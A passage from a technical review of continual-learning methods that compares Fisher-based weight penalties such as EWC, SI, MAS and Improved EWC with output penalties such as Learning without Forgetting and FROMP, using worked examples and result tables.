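| MAS | 97.3 | 73.7 |
| Square root of Fisher | 97.1 | 73.5 |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1 | 73.1 |

The bias alone performed as well as the whole score or better, and removing it reduced performance. It also follows from the theory, but not from SI's original rationale, that larger batches should weaken SI because they contain less noise. With batches of 2,048 examples, SI's accuracy on Split CIFAR fell to 70.0%, while the accuracy of a score based directly on √v stayed at 74.4%. MAS scores correlated with the square root of the Fisher at about 0.9 on the digits and almost 1 on the photographs.

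The case for SI is strong because it rests on a successful prediction and an analysis of the method's parts. The similar accuracies in the lower half of the table are weaker evidence, since scores that differed more might have done equally well on these tasks. The match between SI and √v also weakened on later CIFAR tasks, where the penalty was strong. Benzing offers no general theory of why a square root should be a good score. With the square root, a weight with 100 times the Fisher score of another is penalized only 10 times as strongly for the same change.

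### What a diagonal leaves out

EWC, SI and MAS each give every weight a single importance score, so they penalise a change in one weight as if the others stayed fixed. The two-weight network with output w₁w₂x shows the error this can cause. At weights (1, 1) and x = 1, its Jacobian J is (1, 1). If we treat the output as the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, the Fisher matrix is JᵀJ, whose four entries are all 1. Without the factor of one half, the diagonal of this matrix gives the steps (ε, −ε) and (ε, ε) the same penalty, 2ε². The full matrix gives them penalties of 0 and 4ε². With ε = 0.1, the true squared changes in the output are 0.0001 and 0.0441, close to the full matrix's 0 and 0.04, whereas the diagonal gives 0.02 for both.

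The diagonal therefore penalises harmless combinations of weight changes, which obstructs learning, and penalises harmful ones too little. The second error grows as more weights move together. If n weights each raise the output by ε, the squared change is n²ε², but the diagonal's estimate is nε², which for a thousand weights is too low by a factor of a thousand. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on forgetting under EWC that grows with the number of weights, and attributes this growth to the interactions between weights that the diagonal omits.

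For GPT-3, the full matrix would have about 3 × 10²² entries, which is too many to compute. *FGGM* (2026), which builds masks for weight updates from diagonal scores, also treats using the diagonal as necessary for large language models. Researchers have instead tried to keep the most useful part of what the diagonal discards.

*Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) keeps the interactions between weights in the same layer and drops those between layers. It approximates each layer's block of the matrix by a Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from two small ones. One of the small matrices describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how sensitive the loss is to the layer's outputs. For a GPT-3 weight matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, the full block would have about 23 quadrillion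 entries, while the two small matrices together have about 300 million, twice the number of weights.

Ritter and colleagues trained a small network on 50 pixel-shuffled digit tasks in a row. The Kronecker version kept an average accuracy above 90%, almost as high as that of a network trained on all the tasks at once. The diagonal version did worse on the first task, on the latest task and on average at every penalty strength they showed, and no strength balanced old and new tasks well. A single penalty centred on the latest weights also beat separate penalties for each task, which supports Huszár's correction. But the Kronecker version would not help the two-weight network, whose weights are in different layers.

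A low-rank approximation of the Fisher matrix keeps a few directions in weight space, each spanning all layers. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. At high noise levels, the gradients from different examples point in almost the same direction, so one direction u captures most of the Fisher matrix, and the penalty becomes proportional to (uᵀδ)², where δ is the change in the weights. In a model small enough to hold the full matrix in memory, the diagonal approximation had a relative error close to 1.0 at every noise level tested, about the same as a matrix of zeros. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, replay with the one-direction penalty produced less than half as much forgetting as replay alone or replay with diagonal EWC. Because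 the result depends on a property particular to diffusion models, it gives no reason to expect that one direction would be enough for a language model.

Researchers also use Fisher penalties with LoRA, which changes a weight matrix by adding a product BA to it. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) computes scores for the full weight matrix and penalises the change BA, instead of scoring B and A separately. As in the two-weight network, separate scores can penalise doubling B and halving A, even though this leaves the layer unchanged. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applies diagonal and Kronecker penalties to parameter-efficient methods like LoRA.

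### Five ways to compute the same score

Even the diagonal of the Fisher information is computed in different ways, and papers that use EWC rarely explain how they computed it. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports several versions in public code and compares five.

The exact Fisher computes a gradient for every possible answer to every old example, then averages the squared gradients using the model's probabilities for those answers. A variant that requires less computation does the same for only 500 old examples. The sampled version draws one answer per example from the model, so its estimate is noisier but correct on average. The empirical Fisher replaces the sampled answer with the label in the training data.

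The batched version also uses the training labels, but it adds up the gradients of a batch before squaring. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3 for a weight, the average of the squares is 9, but the square of the sum is 0. Van de Ven suspects that batching became common because PyTorch, a popular library for training networks, gives easy access only to the combined gradient. Two widely used continual-learning libraries compute the scores this way, so it is probably the most common version in the field.

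The test used CIFAR-10, divided into five tasks of two classes each, with a separate output layer for every task. Van de Ven trained each version 30 times and reported the result at that version's best λ.

| Version | Final accuracy (%) ± standard error | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| Sampled answers | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
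| Empirical Fisher | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| Batched | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

Van de Ven concludes that computing the scores exactly is substantially better, and that a developer short of time should use fewer examples before accepting a cruder formula. The results support this only moderately. The exact version scored 1.6 points higher than the empirical one, with a standard error of about 1.0 for the difference if we treat the runs as independent. All five versions beat training without EWC by about 14 points. On an easier test with handwritten digits, all five reached about 99%, compared with 85% without EWC.

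The choice of version had a clearer effect on λ. On the digits, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. If two implementations differ, a λ copied from another paper can therefore make the penalty far too weak or far too strong.

The advice to compute importance scores exactly is hard to follow for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 500 positions in a text would need 25 million gradients, one for each possible token at each position. Sampling needs only one gradient per position and is still correct on average, so it looks like the better compromise.

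The empirical Fisher takes as much compute as sampling but can be very inaccurate. In the one-weight model with p = 0.9, the true score is 0.09. If the labels are "yes" 90% of the time, the empirical score is also 0.09. If they are always "yes", it is 0.1² = 0.01, a ninth of the true score. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the conditions under which the two agree are unlikely to hold in practice. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) warns that the empirical version is a much poorer guide to curvature. Examples that the model already fits well can have almost no influence on the scores, as *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) and *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026)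 point out.

### Away from the old weights

Even carefully computed scores describe the model only at θ*. The one-weight model, which starts at p = 0.9 with a score of 0.09, shows how the estimate ½Fδ² compares with the true forward KL as the weight moves further from θ*.

| New probability of "yes" | Change in w | Estimated KL (nats) | True KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | −0.11 | 0.00051 | 0.00052 |
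| 0.8 | −0.81 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | −2.20 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | +4.71 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The estimate is nearly exact for the smallest change. It is about 40% too low when the model becomes undecided and almost three times too high when it becomes nearly certain. No choice of λ can correct both errors, because λ multiplies both estimates by the same factor.

The scores change as the weights change. In the two-weight network with x = 1, both squared sensitivities are 1 at (1, 1), but they are 0.25 and 4 at (2, 0.5), even though the network computes the same function at both points. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge that online EWC should recompute every old task's scores at the latest weights, which is infeasible without the old data. De Haan and colleagues regard the growing mismatch between the old scores and the current weights as a basic limitation of penalties on weights.

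It is less clear how much outdated curvature estimates matter in practice. When Ritter and colleagues went back to the old data and recomputed the curvature after each of their 50 tasks, accuracy did not change significantly. Their penalty may have kept the weights close enough to their earlier values for the old estimates to hold. Their tasks also differed only in the order of the pixels, which makes them an unusually regular test.

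Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the scores by training an agent on the Atari game Breakout and adding random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on low-scoring weights did less damage than the same amount spread evenly, so the scores contained information about importance. But noise confined to weights that had no effect according to the Fisher information, which should have been harmless, did as much damage as the noise on low-scoring weights. They concluded that EWC was overconfident that certain weights did not matter.

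Evidence from language models suggests that the absolute size of the scores can be far off. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, wrote new facts into compressed language models by moving each weight only within its rounding interval. Their predictions of how much a model could absorb, based on the diagonal Fisher, were wrong by a factor of up to 383. A constant error of that size would do little harm in EWC, where tuning λ can correct for it, but it would make the penalty useless for predicting how much the model's outputs will change.

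## Choosing what an importance score should preserve

EWC, SI and MAS each start from a way of scoring weights. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, published in November 2026, Davide Wiest instead starts by stating which quantity of the old behaviour must not change, then derives the penalty from that. EWC is a special case, and the derivation shows that it is flawed because the examples a model has learned best have almost no influence on the scores.

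### From a preserved quantity to a penalty

Let q(θ) be the quantity to preserve and C the set of values that count as preserved. Learning the new task is then a constrained problem:

minimise L_new(θ) subject to q(θ) ∈ C

Wiest softens the constraint into a penalty, the squared distance from q to C, averaged over the old examples a:

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · average over a of dist( q(a, θ), C )²

Computing this penalty exactly would require the old data at every step. Wiest therefore approximates it near the old weights θ*, so a developer can compute the required quantities once and store them.

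Suppose the quantity to preserve is the loss on each old example. Then q(a, θ) is the example's new loss minus its old loss, C contains only the number 0, and the squared distance is q². For a small weight change δ, the loss changes by about gₐᵀδ, where gₐ is the gradient of that example's loss at θ*. Squaring and averaging gives

average of (gₐᵀδ)² = δᵀMδ, with M = average of gₐgₐᵀ

If the loss is the negative log-probability of the training label, gₐ is the gradient of the log-probability with its sign flipped, and squaring removes the sign. M is then the empirical Fisher, and its diagonal gives the importance scores used in common implementations of EWC.

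This gives the empirical Fisher a justification of its own. The usual arguments for EWC concern the exact Fisher, which the empirical version can approximate badly. Wiest's derivation does not depend on how close the two are, and it works for any differentiable loss, including losses that don't involve probabilities. But because q² grows whether the loss rises or falls, the penalty also discourages changes that would improve the model on old examples.

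### Why well-learned examples barely count

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of an example's loss therefore has two parts:

g = Jᵀr

The Jacobian J measures how the logits change with the weights. The output-loss gradient r measures how the loss changes with the logits. For a classifier, r is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Since M contains ggᵀ, each example's contribution is proportional to |r|², the squared size of r.

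In a two-class problem, if the model gives the right class a probability of 99%, r is (−0.01, 0.01) and |r|² is 0.0002. If it gives the right class 60%, r is (−0.4, 0.4) and |r|² is 0.32. When the logits of both examples are equally sensitive to the weights, the well-learned example counts 1/1,600 as much as the other.

This is consistent with the aim of preserving the loss, because a tiny weight change alters the loss of a well-learned example very little. But larger changes can raise the loss much more than the gradient predicts. If further training lowers the gap between the right and wrong logits by 5, the first example drops from 99% to 40%, and its loss rises by 0.91, about 18 times the 0.05 that its gradient predicts. The loss of the 60% example rises by 4.09. The squares of these two increases differ by a factor of about 20, so it is reasonable for the 60% example to count for more,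 but 1,600 times more is far too much. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) tested local approximations of the old loss and found them accurate reasonably far from the old weights but not beyond. The flaw should therefore matter most when the new task moves the model a long way.

Part of the problem was already known in 2018, when Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues pointed out in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* that EWC's scores can be nearly zero at the end of training, which leaves a negligible penalty. They instead kept a running average of squared gradients during training and combined it with a score similar to SI's. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), scores from the fully trained model produced a penalty about one ten-thousandth the size of the loss on the data, so the researchers computed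 the scores at the tenth epoch, before training had converged.

If every score is too small, a larger λ can compensate, but it cannot correct an imbalance between examples. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) rescales the scores of each task, which balances the tasks against each other but does not change the imbalance between examples within a task.

The exact Fisher has a milder form of the imbalance, because it also counts the unlikely wrong answer, which has a large gradient. With two classes and probability p for the right one, the average of |r|² is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.0198 at 99% and 0.48 at 60%, a ratio of 24. At 99% the exact value is 99 times the empirical one, although both approach zero as p approaches 1. This difference counts against the argument by Chaudhry and colleagues that the two versions behave very similarly once the model is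 confidently right.

### Reversing the logits

In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) proposed EWC-DR, a fix for classifiers that takes one extra line of code. When computing importance scores, it flips the sign of every logit before converting the logits into probabilities. The class the model considered most likely becomes the least likely, so a confidently correct example has a large loss and a large gradient. Training and prediction still use the ordinary logits.

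With two classes, reversal turns a probability of p into 1 − p, and |r|² becomes 2p², which is 1.96 when p is 0.99 and 0.72 when p is 0.6. Reversal therefore overcorrects the imbalance, making the well-learned example count 2.7 times as much as the uncertain one.

Liu and Chang also criticise MAS. Its score for a weight in the final layer grows with the size of the corresponding logit, whether positive or negative. A strongly negative logit belongs to a class to which the model assigns almost no probability, so protecting its weights restricts new learning for little benefit. Liu and Chang computed final-layer scores from the training images of one CIFAR-100 class and added them up for each of five classes. EWC's total for the right class was 0.2. MAS's total was 25.5 for the right class and as high as 18.1 for a wrong one, while EWC-DR's was 41.4 for the right class and at most 11.1 for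 a wrong one. The problem can still occur with reversal, because the class with the lowest logit becomes the most probable. If that logit is far below the others, the class's weights can score about as high as those of the right class.

In their main experiments, Liu and Chang trained image classifiers from scratch on a growing set of classes without storing old images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the network learned 50 classes first and then five groups of ten. Its final accuracy on all 100 classes was 11.4% with EWC, 21.1% with MAS and 66.2% with EWC-DR. Across 18 combinations of dataset and class schedule, EWC-DR beat EWC by 7 to 55 percentage points.

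They also trained a model that handles images and text on four tasks in sequence. On the second task, judging statements about pairs of photographs, accuracy started at about 73%. After two further tasks it was 52% with EWC and 67% with EWC-DR. The model learned the last task equally well with both methods, reaching about 59%, so EWC-DR's better retention did not come from learning less.

Some of these large gains may come from a stronger penalty overall. The right-class total in the CIFAR-100 example was about 190 times larger with reversal, and raising λ would also have strengthened EWC's penalty. Isolating the benefit of weighting the examples differently requires tuning λ separately for each score.

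### Improved EWC

Wiest removes the dependence on |r|² by changing the quantity to preserve. In Improved EWC, q is the model's full output for an old example, and C contains every output with the same loss as the old one, like a contour line on a map where height is loss. EWC penalises a change in loss, while Improved EWC penalises the output's distance from C. Where the model fits an example well, the loss is nearly flat, so an output can move far from C with very little change in loss, but its distance from C is still large.

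Close to the old output, the contour is approximately straight. The output changes Δz that stay on it are those with rᵀΔz = 0, and the squared distance of any other change from the line is

(rᵀΔz)² / |r|²

Replacing Δz with its approximation Jδ gives (gᵀδ)² / |r|². This is EWC's term for the example, divided by |r|² to cancel the unwanted weighting. Suppose a weight change lowers the right logit by 0.1 and raises the wrong one by 0.1. EWC's penalty before averaging is 0.000004 for the 99% example and 0.0064 for the 60% example. Dividing by 0.0002 and 0.32 gives 0.02 in both cases, which is the squared length of the change in the logits.

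Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, had already introduced this normalisation to speed up training. The optimisers they studied divide by the Fisher matrix instead of multiplying by it, so the factor |r|² has the opposite effect there and gives well-learned examples too much influence on the updates. Wiest adds a derivation of the same formula from a statement about what to preserve, and allows other ways of measuring distance between outputs.

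For a model that predicts a single number with a squared-error loss, |r|² cancels completely and M becomes the average of JᵀJ. The penalty then locally approximates function distance, which is the average squared change in outputs. EWC with the empirical Fisher would instead weight each example by its current squared error, so it would barely protect nearly exact predictions.

The full formula for the score of weight i adds a small number τ to the denominator, a step called damping:

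Ωᵢ = average over a of gₐ,ᵢ² / ( |rₐ|² + τ )

In the main tests, Wiest sets τ to 0.01 times the median of the nonzero values of |r|². Because τ scales with the median, multiplying the whole loss by 10 leaves the scores unchanged, whereas ordinary EWC scores would grow by a factor of 100.

Damping is necessary because an example with exactly zero loss gradient would otherwise give 0/0. With damping, such an example contributes nothing to the scores, and if every example has zero gradient, the penalty disappears. Damping also reduces the weight of examples that the model fits much better than most, and the better the fit, the greater the reduction. Suppose the median example has a probability of 99% for the right class, so τ is 0.000002. The median example keeps 99% of its full weight, but an example at 99.99% keeps only about 1%. That is about 100 times less than the median example, compared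 with 10,000 times less under ordinary EWC. Damping therefore brings back only a small part of ordinary EWC's flaw, but it does so for the examples that the flaw affected most.

For two classes, the weights that the different scores attach to an example are easy to compare:

| Probability of the right class | Empirical Fisher | Exact Fisher | Logit reversal | Improved EWC, without damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
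| 99% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 1.96 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1 |

In the last row, either the model is confidently wrong or the label is wrong. The empirical Fisher gives this example the most protection of the three, and logit reversal gives it the least.

### How much the repair helps

Wiest's most careful test used ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 kinds of object. A pre-trained image model learned the classes in ten groups of 20 using LoRA, and Wiest computed importance scores from 128 examples per group. Wiest chose λ using separate validation images, then ran EWC and Improved EWC on the same ten class orders. Final accuracy averaged 64.2% with EWC and 66.2% with Improved EWC, a gain of 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Accuracy was 28.1% without any penalty and 82.0% when the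 model trained on all classes together.

The comparison is fair in most respects, since Wiest fixed the procedure in advance and rescaled all the scores to the same average. But the best λ for both methods was the largest of the five values tried. A stronger penalty might have improved either method, so we don't know how much they differ at their best settings. A Fisher score computed from sampled answers reached 64.8%, which was not clearly better than the empirical version.

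Removing the whole effect of |r|² may not be best. In one validation run on ImageNet-R, raising the damping factor from 0.01 to 1 improved accuracy by 2.6 points. At that setting, the median example has only half the weight of an example with a very large gradient. One run is weak evidence, but it is a reason to tune the damping factor.

The language test used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion weights, and three tasks from TRACE, a benchmark for continual learning. Wiest ran all six task orders with two random seeds each. Improved EWC scored 0.11 points lower than EWC, with an interval from −1.48 to 1.27. This is weak evidence about which score is better, because neither penalty changed the average much. It was 57.0% with EWC, 56.9% with Improved EWC and 57.0% with no penalty. Training on the three tasks together reached 63.9%, so there was room to improve.

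A broader study covered five kinds of task and included a variant of Improved EWC that gives extra weight to examples whose gradients point in new directions.

| Task and measure | No penalty | EWC | EWC-DR | Improved EWC | Improved EWC, diversity weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, accuracy (%) | 29.0 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
| TRACE, score (%) | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 62.7 |
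| Forecasting, error | 0.273 | 0.239 | – | 0.242 | 0.238 |
| Outlining objects in images, overlap (%) | 9.2 | 9.5 | 30.8 | 46.8 | 42.7 |
| Image generation, error | 0.0676 | 0.0296 | – | 0.0298 | 0.0293 |

These figures are less reliable than those of the held-out tests, because Wiest selected the settings on the same measures that the table reports. On TRACE, for example, the variant with diversity weighting leads by three points in the table, but it scored 56.5%, slightly below EWC, in the held-out test, which replaced one of the three tasks. On ImageNet-R, EWC-DR did worse than EWC once each had its own λ. Its large advantage in Liu and Chang's experiments therefore does not carry over to every setting, perhaps because they trained networks from scratch while this test adapted a pre-trained one.

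The biggest gain, in outlining objects, is the hardest to explain. If the imbalance between examples were the cause, Improved EWC should have made their contributions much more equal. Wiest measured the contributions in four simpler settings. In classification and regression, EWC's contributions spanned more than three orders of magnitude between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and Improved EWC reduced the range by more than a factor of ten. In image generation and a two-class version of the outlining task, the two methods had similar ranges. Something else may have produced the gain there, such as a difference in how well the search for λ worked.

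### Mislabelled examples

A mislabelled example often has a large loss gradient, because the model continues to favour the correct class. EWC would therefore be expected to protect mislabelled examples more strongly than correct ones. Wiest tested this with a small network that sorted 512 random points into two classes, after flipping 5% of the labels. Over 20 runs, |r|² averaged about 81 times as much for the flipped examples as for the others. The flipped examples contributed 78% of the total score under EWC, but only 5%, their share of the data, under Improved EWC.

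The flipped labels also changed which combination of weights EWC protected most. Wiest compared the most protected direction in weight space with the one that the correctly labelled examples alone would give, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). EWC scored 0.43 and Improved EWC scored 1.00. With 20% of the labels flipped, EWC scored higher, at 0.88, and Improved EWC again scored 1.00, although the flipped examples still supplied 74% of EWC's total.

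The effect on accuracy can be large. Wiest trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with random label errors and tested them on correct labels. When the share of errors rose from zero to 25%, accuracy fell from 56.2% to 27.7% with EWC, from 59.3% to 46.0% with EWC-DR and from 59.8% to 53.2% with Improved EWC. These results again use the best settings found for each method, but the choice of settings is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one at 25%.

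Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, found a related effect in larger image models. They measured how many directions the final-layer gradients spread over. In a dataset with real human labelling errors, 39.7% of all examples had wrong labels, compared with 94.4% of the 100 examples that contributed most to the spread. This result does not confirm the 78% figure, because it concerns the variety of gradient directions and not the size of importance scores, but it suggests that labelling errors can shape matrices of this kind outside toy problems.

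A model can also memorise wrong labels. The gradients for those examples then shrink like those of any well-learned example, so EWC no longer gives them extra weight. Improved EWC protects mislabelled and correctly labelled examples equally once the model has memorised them, because its formula doesn't account for whether a label is correct.

### Deciding what is worth preserving

Wiest's framework, Continual Learning as an Optimization Constraint, turns a chosen quantity into a penalty but does not determine which quantity to choose, so an accurate penalty can still protect the wrong thing. Preserving the loss, for example, does not constrain how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. If the model gives the right answer 60% and two others 30% and 10%, moving a little probability from the second answer to the third leaves the loss unchanged. EWC with the exact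 Fisher resists that shift, but EWC with the empirical Fisher and Improved EWC do not. This matters for language models because many next words can be acceptable, and the training text contains only one of them.

Developers can also choose to protect some old behaviour less. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) applies EWC to agents that learn by trial and error and sometimes break safety limits. It divides each example's squared gradient by one plus the example's safety cost. An example with a cost of 9 therefore counts a tenth as much as it would with no cost, which makes it easier for the agent to unlearn unsafe behaviour. The choice of costs determines what the agent retains, and the costs may need rescaling if their typical size changes over time.

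Even a well-chosen quantity loses detail when a developer stores only its average. Suppose a weight matters greatly for one old example in a thousand and not at all for the rest. Its average score is a thousandth of what that example alone would give, so the penalty barely protects the weight, and the model can lose a rare ability while still performing well on common tasks. Reweighting the examples changes the average but cannot recover which inputs depended on which weights. In the held-out ImageNet-R test, adding diversity weighting to Improved EWC changed accuracy by less than 0.01 points. Wiest suggests storing several sets of scores for different kinds of input, which takes more memory, or recomputing the scores as the model changes.

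## Penalising changes in outputs directly

An output penalty keeps the comparison inputs instead of reducing them to average importance scores. At each training step, the developer adds the difference between the two models' outputs on these inputs to the new-task loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, then calculates how changing each weight would affect that difference. Since the reference model never changes, the developer can run it on the inputs once in advance and store its outputs.

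### How the gradient replaces importance scores

Suppose the penalty is half the average squared difference in outputs:

D(θ) = average over x of ½ |f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)|²

By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇D(θ) = average over x of J_θ(x)ᵀ ( f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x) )

The bracketed term is the drift of each output. The transposed Jacobian distributes this drift across the weights according to how strongly each weight affects each output. The penalty does not pull back a weight that has no effect on these outputs, however far that weight has moved.

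Near the reference, the bracket is approximately Jδ, where δ is the change in the weights. The gradient is then about JᵀJδ, the same as for an importance penalty that uses the full matrix JᵀJ. Importance is implicit here, so the developer never has to store the matrix or reduce it to a diagonal. Backpropagation computes the product of Jᵀ and the drift without writing out J. Each step also recomputes the importance, because the Jacobian J is evaluated at the current weights.

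The two-weight network w₂ · relu(w₁ · x) shows why this matters. Suppose training has moved (w₁, w₂) from (1, 1) to (2, 0.6), so that the output for the comparison input x = 1 has risen from 1 to 1.2. The Jacobian is now (0.6, 2), and the gradient of the penalty is 0.2 × (0.6, 2) = (0.12, 0.4). A training step on the penalty therefore lowers both weights, and the output falls back towards 1. EWC with importance scores from (1, 1) would pull w₁ down and w₂ up. A tenth of the way back, the weights would be (1.9, 0.64) and the output would be 1.216, which is further from 1 than before.

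Forward KL works the same way. Here J measures how the logits respond to the weights, and the bracket becomes the new probabilities minus the reference probabilities. If the reference gives two answers 0.9 and 0.1 and the new model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the differences are −0.1 and 0.1, so a training step raises the first logit and lowers the second.

### Old outputs on new inputs

The new training data is the easiest source of comparison inputs. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, used it for image classifiers with a separate output layer for each task. They first ran every new image through the original network and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old classes. Then they added an output layer for the new classes and trained only that layer. Finally, they trained the whole network to predict the new labels and reproduce the recorded probabilities. For example,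 a photograph of a bird had two targets, its species and the original network's probabilities for the thousand ImageNet classes.

For the second target, the loss is

L_old = − Σ y′ᵢ ln ŷ′ᵢ

Here y′ and ŷ′ are the recorded and current probabilities after softening, which takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. This turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, so small probabilities count for more. The loss differs from the forward KL between the softened distributions only by a constant. Other measures of the difference worked about as well.

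The original network scored about 57% on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage points it lost after learning each new task. Joint training, in the last column, also uses the original images and labels.

| New task | Fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Indoor scenes | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Bird species | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
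| Handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The penalty always helped, but it helped least with the digits, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. With joint training, the network learned the digits and lost almost nothing, so most of the 7.3 points lost with the penalty must be due to comparing the models on unsuitable inputs. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the method as treating new examples as a possibly poor sample of the old tasks. A larger network lost even more with the penalty when it learned the birds, 8.2 points compared with 0.2 under joint training.

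Li and Hoiem also compared the output penalty with a penalty on plain weight distance, which they tried at several strengths on two pairs of tasks. The output penalty gave better combinations of old and new accuracy. Their explanation is that many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the outputs. The output penalty has a weakness when tasks arrive in sequence. The method records the old outputs again from the latest network each time, so any earlier drift becomes part of the next target.

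### A memory of old examples

A developer who can keep some of the old data can compare the models on that data instead. Benjamin and colleagues tested this on eight pixel-shuffled versions of the digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 400 nodes each. They kept 1,024 earlier examples, divided equally among the past tasks. For each example, they also saved the network's prediction at the end of training on that example's task. They then penalised the distance between the saved predictions and the current ones.

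With the output penalty, accuracy on the first task held up better than with EWC or with retraining on the same 1,024 examples, but not better than with Synaptic Intelligence. The comparison with retraining is more informative than the one with EWC, because Benjamin and colleagues tuned both the penalty and retraining but ran EWC with its published settings. The penalty stops pushing once the network reproduces its old prediction, whereas retraining pushes the network towards full certainty about each stored label. They suggest that retraining overfits the stored examples.

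Storing examples takes memory, but so does EWC, which stores a copy of the old weights and a score for each one. By Benjamin and colleagues' count, that is 1,148,820 extra numbers for this network, as many as in 1,465 digit images. (Two numbers per weight for a network of this shape come to somewhat fewer, about 957,000, or 1,220 images.) With layers of 2,000 nodes, their figure rises to 15,489 images, while the number of stored examples does not need to grow with the network.

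### Choosing and weighting the memory

A small memory protects more if the examples are well chosen. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) traces this line of work to Titsias and colleagues, who in 2020 stored a few inputs that summarise the function a network has learned. They treated the network's last layer as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to all the weights, in a method known as FROMP.

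FROMP ranks old examples by how sharply the loss curves as the logit changes. With two classes and probability p for one of them, this curvature is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 for an example at 50% and 0.0099 for one at 99%, so FROMP keeps examples near the boundary between the classes, where a small drift can change the predicted class. The exact Fisher gives most weight to the same examples. Ranking the old examples takes one pass through the data.

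The penalty for each old task is

(τ/2) · (m − m₀)ᵀ K⁻¹ (m − m₀)

Here m lists the current predictions on that task's stored examples, m₀ lists the predictions from before the new training began, and τ sets the strength. K is the kernel, a matrix that describes which predictions tend to move together. For examples i and j its entry is

Kᵢⱼ = Λᵢ J(xᵢ) V J(xⱼ)ᵀ Λⱼ

where Λ is the curvature used for the ranking and V is a diagonal matrix with an uncertainty for each weight. A weight's uncertainty shrinks as its Fisher score grows. FROMP therefore still uses importance scores, but to decide how to compare outputs and not which weights to hold in place.

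Suppose two stored examples are near-duplicates, with 1 on the diagonal of K and 0.9 off it. If both predictions rise by 0.1, the penalty before multiplying by τ/2 is 0.0105, so the duplicate adds almost nothing to the penalty for one example alone. If one rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, because under the old model the two predictions should move together. Without the kernel, the penalty would be 0.02 in either case.

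Pan and colleagues tested FROMP on ten pixel-shuffled digit tasks and on Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five pairs. VCL, another method in the table, penalises changes to the weights and learns an uncertainty for each one.

| Method | Accuracy, shuffled digits (%) | Accuracy, Split MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 84 | 63.1 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 86 | 98.9 |
| VCL with random stored examples | 94.6 | 98.2 |
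| Titsias and colleagues' method | 94.3 | 97.8 |
| Random examples, no kernel | 87.9 | 98.5 |
| Chosen examples, no kernel | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| Random examples with kernel | 94.6 | 99.0 |
| FROMP | 94.9 | 99.0 |

FROMP beat EWC by a wide margin, but EWC stored no examples. VCL with stored examples came within 0.3 points of FROMP on the shuffled digits, and Synaptic Intelligence came within 0.1 points on Split MNIST without storing any. On the shuffled digits, choosing the examples or adding the kernel alone gave nearly the whole benefit of doing both, so the two seem to correct much the same problem.

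The choice of examples mattered more on small photographs and with a small memory. With ten stored examples, average accuracy was 70% when FROMP selected them and 45% when they were selected at random. The kernel added little there. Forgetting was similar for FROMP and EWC in this test, with scores on earlier tasks falling by an average of 2.6 and 2.3 points respectively, but FROMP learned new tasks better. It scored 6.1 points higher on them than a network trained on each task alone, while EWC scored only 0.2 points higher.

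### Weight and output penalties under one protocol

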